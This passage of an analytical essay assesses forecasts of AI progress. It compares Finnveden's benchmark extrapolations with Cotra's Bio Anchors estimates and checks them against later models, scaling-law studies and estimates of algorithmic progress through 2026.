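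| Parameters | 7e13 | 2e12 |
| Tokens | 2.5e13 | 4e13 |
| Cotra's median size relative to this model | 4 times | 150 times |

The gap may be larger, because the fitted loss formula behind Finnveden's new graph implies even smaller models than the rule of 20 and would put the 90% point at about 7e11 parameters. A stricter milestone reduces the gap but doesn't close it. In 2023, Finnveden thought a 95% average was about three orders of magnitude of compute away. Starting from the estimate he used for GPT-4, 2e25 FLOP, that gives 2e28 FLOP and about 1.3e13 parameters by the rule of 20. Cotra's median parameter count is 23 times that.

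A commenter tried to estimate the gap in 2022 by overlaying graphs from DeepMind's paper and extending the lines. The commenter estimated by eye that performance requiring 1e27 FLOP under the old scaling laws would require only 1e25 under the new ones. Together with the rise in Cotra's anchor, this put the two methods about four orders of magnitude apart. This made the commenter trust the benchmark method less, because that method implied that success was only about one order of magnitude away, which seemed implausible.

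Finnveden didn't think the method gave the right answer. The graph used Kaplan's law for unlimited data, in which data grows slowly, but his projections already used the other law, which requires more data. The two laboratories' losses also weren't comparable, because losses can depend on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it. A year later, Finnveden calculated the fall in benchmark compute as 1.3 orders of magnitude, not two. Adding the 2.5 from his replica gives a total of 3.8, which is close to the commenter's, but starting from Cotra's worked example gives only about 2.3.

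A model with 2e12 parameters is inside Cotra's 80% interval, so the projections still don't contradict the draft, as Finnveden claimed. But the benchmarks no longer support the median. Anyone who accepts both premises should now expect human-level performance from a much smaller network than Cotra did. Someone who trusts the brain estimate more can conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, as the commenter on natural language processing argued.

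Parameters may also be the wrong thing to compare. Developers can reach the same loss with a large network and little data or a smaller one and more data, so no single size goes with a given level of ability. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has at least 100,000 synapses per second lived, while a Chinchilla-style model gets 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* lists the change in scaling laws among the reasons leading models shrank. Developers also trained small models on more data than the laws recommend, and trained them to imitate larger ones. Hilton and colleagues suggested measuring size by the FLOP a network uses each time it runs, at least when comparing very different designs. That would bring the comparison closer to Cotra's starting point, the brain's FLOP per second, and avoid part of the uncertain conversion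 to parameters.

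## How well have the projections held up?

Finnveden added newer models to his graph in April 2022 and May 2023, and on average they fell close to the trend he had fitted to the GPT-3 series. But most of the projection remained untested. The largest of the new models, GPT-4, used about 60 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and he had forecast near-optimal scores at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much.

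### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google's PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5e24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. Google did not report PaLM's loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the model's size and data with the Kaplan scaling laws. He found in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* that PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, on the trend for common sense and reading comprehension, and below it for passage completion, Winograd-style pronoun questions and factual questions. Scores on ANLI, which had only begun to rise with GPT-3, improved a lot, but the size of the improvement was not surprising for an S-curve.

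The average across categories was almost exactly on trend. Finnveden put little weight on this result because his equal weighting of the categories was arbitrary. Later evidence suggests that the choice of weights matters less than he feared. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, so most sensible weightings would probably give similar averages.

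One commenter thought PaLM's result was unsurprising because Google had followed the Kaplan recipe. Finnveden's formula gives about 7e11 training tokens for a model of PaLM's size, and PaLM was trained on 7.8e11. Its result therefore doesn't test whether the method works for models with a different mix of size and data.

PaLM-2 showed a similar pattern in 2023, but its parameter count (340 billion) and training data (3.6 trillion tokens) were known only from a leak reported by CNBC. Finnveden estimated its Chinchilla-equivalent compute at 3.9e24 to 1.4e25 FLOP, which puts the model slightly above the average trend at the low end of the range and slightly below it at the high end. Google reported scores with one worked example in the prompt instead of several, so he redrew the graph using one-example scores for the older models.

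OpenAI published comparable GPT-4 scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and matched it on HellaSwag, which is about everyday events. It scored below it on WinoGrande and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. The average was again on trend.

Finnveden suspected that "on trend" results were actually slightly below what should be expected. The original graph shows what a model of a given size should score with OpenAI's 2020 methods, and researchers had two years to improve those methods before PaLM. If methods had become three times as efficient each year, PaLM should have scored like a 2020 model with nine times its compute. If the compute needed had halved only every three years, as Cotra assumed for short-horizon training, the factor would be 1.6, too small to notice among such noisy points. The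 2023 graph already accounted for the Chinchilla improvement in GPT-4, but Finnveden still expected other advances and fine-tuning to lift GPT-4 above the line.

### The benchmarks wore out

Checking the main forecast directly would require current models' scores on all 11 categories, including SAT analogies and word unscrambling, but developers have moved on to harder tests. Finnveden welcomed this shift in 2022 because a nearly solved benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress. He named MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as more informative.

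MMLU has since become saturated too. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. On Finnveden's scale, with chance at 25% and the maximum at 93%, those scores become 0.28, 0.90 and 0.96.

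GPT-4 reached 0.9 on MMLU with about 2e25 FLOP, while Finnveden's Chinchilla graph projected that a 90% average across his set of tests would take 25 times as much. This is weak evidence against the curve, because MMLU is a single test from outside his set and GPT-4 was below trend on two tests inside it. The result also fits his original, looser forecast that near-optimal scores would take at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year for three years, GPT-4's compute was worth about 1,700 times GPT-3's.

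### Do S-curves extrapolate well?

A commenter on the 2023 update objected that sigmoids predict neural networks' performance poorly and recommended the Broken Neural Scaling Law instead. This formula joins several power laws with smooth bends, so the slope near the bottom of the curve doesn't determine the slope near the top.

Finnveden replied that his data points were much too noisy to extend a line from the last few. A practical compromise might be to fit a separate power law to scores above about 50%. He reasoned that if the commenter was right, the speed at which models improve on guessing would be little help in predicting how fast they approach the maximum, which seemed plausible to him. Another problem is that the formula with one bend has six constants to fit for each benchmark, and the GPT-3 series provides eight points.

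Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had far more data. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Their own formula has only two constants:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled to account for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. They fitted both formulas to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. At least over this range, the broken law's extra bend brought no clear advantage. The mean error was 2.0 percentage points for the simple formula and 2.5 for the broken law, and each was more accurate on six benchmarks. The simple formula did better on ARC and WinoGrande, and the broken law did better on HellaSwag.

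The simple formula also gives an S-curve, but it is lopsided: it is steepest at a score of 0.37 and levels off more gradually than Finnveden's. If the two curves have the same slope at 0.5, the lopsided one needs about 20% more orders of magnitude of compute to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. This difference is modest compared with the other uncertainties in his forecast.

Predicting scores directly from compute worked better than Finnveden's method of predicting loss first and then scores from loss, because the errors of the two steps compound. He had used loss because the GPT-3 models had very different ratios of training data to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues handled different ratios by using separate terms for parameters and tokens, and their mean error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, some with as many as 160 tokens per parameter.

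In 2023, Epoch AI tested a method much like Finnveden's over longer extrapolations. It collected scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It then fitted a sigmoid to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. The mean error on overall scores was 6 percentage points when predicting one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it grew when predicting further. The method also needed models that had already made some progress, since a sharp rise is hard to predict from scores near chance.

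Individual tasks were less predictable. Epoch AI could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but missed some by much more, especially multiple-choice tasks. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attributed this partly to the scoring of such tests, which depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but that of one wrong answer from 8% to 24%, it now gets the question wrong.

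Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families. For about 90% of ARC's harder questions, the raw probability that models assigned to the right answer rose steadily with compute (a correlation above 0.75). When they compared this probability with those of the wrong options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40% of questions, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. Much of this noise should cancel out in an average over many questions, which may be why Finnveden's averages stayed on trend while individual categories strayed.

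None of these studies tested a forecast five or six orders of magnitude ahead, as Finnveden's was.

### Loss and ability came apart

Finnveden's central assumption was that models with equal loss would get about equal scores. That looks reasonable for the models he studied, which were trained only to predict text. Developers have since added a large second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Loss measured before that stage can't reflect what the model gains from it.

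In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress (*Perplexity and Intelligence*). The losses were all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Although GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, they differ little in loss, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index of model capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off.

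Individual models show the same gap. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences may mean little, but the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain that way.

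Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but that loss does not depend on the second stage. Finnveden's curves are likewise best read as forecasts for models without reinforcement learning.

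Loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small, so the measurements may exaggerate the change. Scores on capability indexes did not accelerate as much.

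### How much 2020 compute is a 2026 model worth?

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 1e26 FLOP. That limit is about 300 times GPT-3's compute, well short of the 1,000 times that Finnveden considered the minimum for near-optimal scores. But his forecast assumed 2020 methods, so it should be compared with the compute a developer would have needed in 2020 to train an equally good model. That amount depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

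| Fall in compute needed | Gain over six years | 1e26 FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Half every three years (Cotra's short-horizon assumption) | 4 times | 4e26 FLOP |
| Threefold a year | 730 times | 7e28 FLOP |
| Sixfold a year | 47,000 times | 5e30 FLOP |

If progress is threefold a year, the ceiling falls between 3e28 and 3e29 FLOP, the range where Finnveden thought near-optimal performance more likely than not. At sixfold, the ceiling is more than ten times the top of that range and half of Cotra's short-horizon median of 1e31. The result is very sensitive to the rate. Any rate between 2.6-fold and 3.8-fold puts the ceiling in Finnveden's range, and 6.8-fold raises it to Cotra's median.

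Algorithmic progress also seems to have sped up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Since capabilities also depend on compute, Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress must have sped up more, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Five years of threefold progress a year, followed by one year at 2.5 times that growth rate, would make 1e26 FLOP equivalent to about 4e29 FLOP, slightly above Finnveden's range.

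Multiplying yearly gains also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many don't. In his made-up example, a new design saves about 10% of the compute at 1e20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 1e25. A rate measured on small models may therefore be too low for large ones. No one has trained a model with 2020 methods and 1e29 FLOP, so there is nothing to check the conversion against.

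The ceiling includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it covers only "most" models. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and took 3e26 FLOP as an example. At sixfold progress, that would be 1.4e31 FLOP in 2020 terms, just above Cotra's short-horizon median. Some smaller models may also have learned partly from larger ones, and their own training compute wouldn't include the compute used to train the larger ones.

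The uncertainties are too large for the conversion to show which of the two estimates was closer. It does suggest that Finnveden's range for near-optimal scores was reasonable, as long as progress was around threefold a year. He seems to have underestimated what such a model could do, though. He expected routine assistance and simple code, but in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) Alexander described models completing tasks that take people hours. Reinforcement learning, which Finnveden's forecast left out, probably accounts for part of the difference.

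### Why Cotra's dates came out too late

Alexander concluded that Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected this progress to make compute about 30% more effective each year, but the later estimate was 200%, or a threefold improvement. Spending growth and the fall in computing prices were close to the forecast. Longer training runs, which Cotra had left out, also added some growth. In total, effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

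Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700. The error in algorithmic progress alone accounts for a factor of about 150, or roughly three quarters of the gap when measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark faster than something as broad as transformative AI. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, and even the 16-month figure was too slow. It implies a 23-fold gain in efficiency over six years, compared with 730-fold at the later estimate. Alexander attributes the gap to AlexNet being an easy target, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Measured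 rates can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

Cotra's draft also capped total improvement by 2100 at about two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon anchor. At threefold a year, researchers passed that cap in a little over four years.

Changing the inputs moves the forecast a long way. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that included AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into it in 2025 and got 2030. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought, but the draft gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, blamed such overconfidence on the model's use of single values for the rates of progress instead of a range.

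Alexander's diagnosis is about how fast effective compute grew, and it leaves open whether Cotra correctly estimated how much compute a transformative model needs. He thought the anchors fitted AI's progress since 2020 well, but conceded that this might be luck. He also argued that horizons of seconds were now ruled out, because models can do most tasks of that length without being transformative. He thought horizons of years were probably unnecessary. But a task's length can differ from its effective horizon length in Cotra's sense, because a model can learn to do long tasks by training mostly on short ones.

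Critics in a later forum discussion were harsher. One rejected both Cotra's compute requirements and the rates of progress, which would leave little of the original forecast intact. Another participant recalled adjusting the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet years earlier and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing parameters to fit what they already believe. The participant recalled that working with the spreadsheet had instead changed their intuitions.
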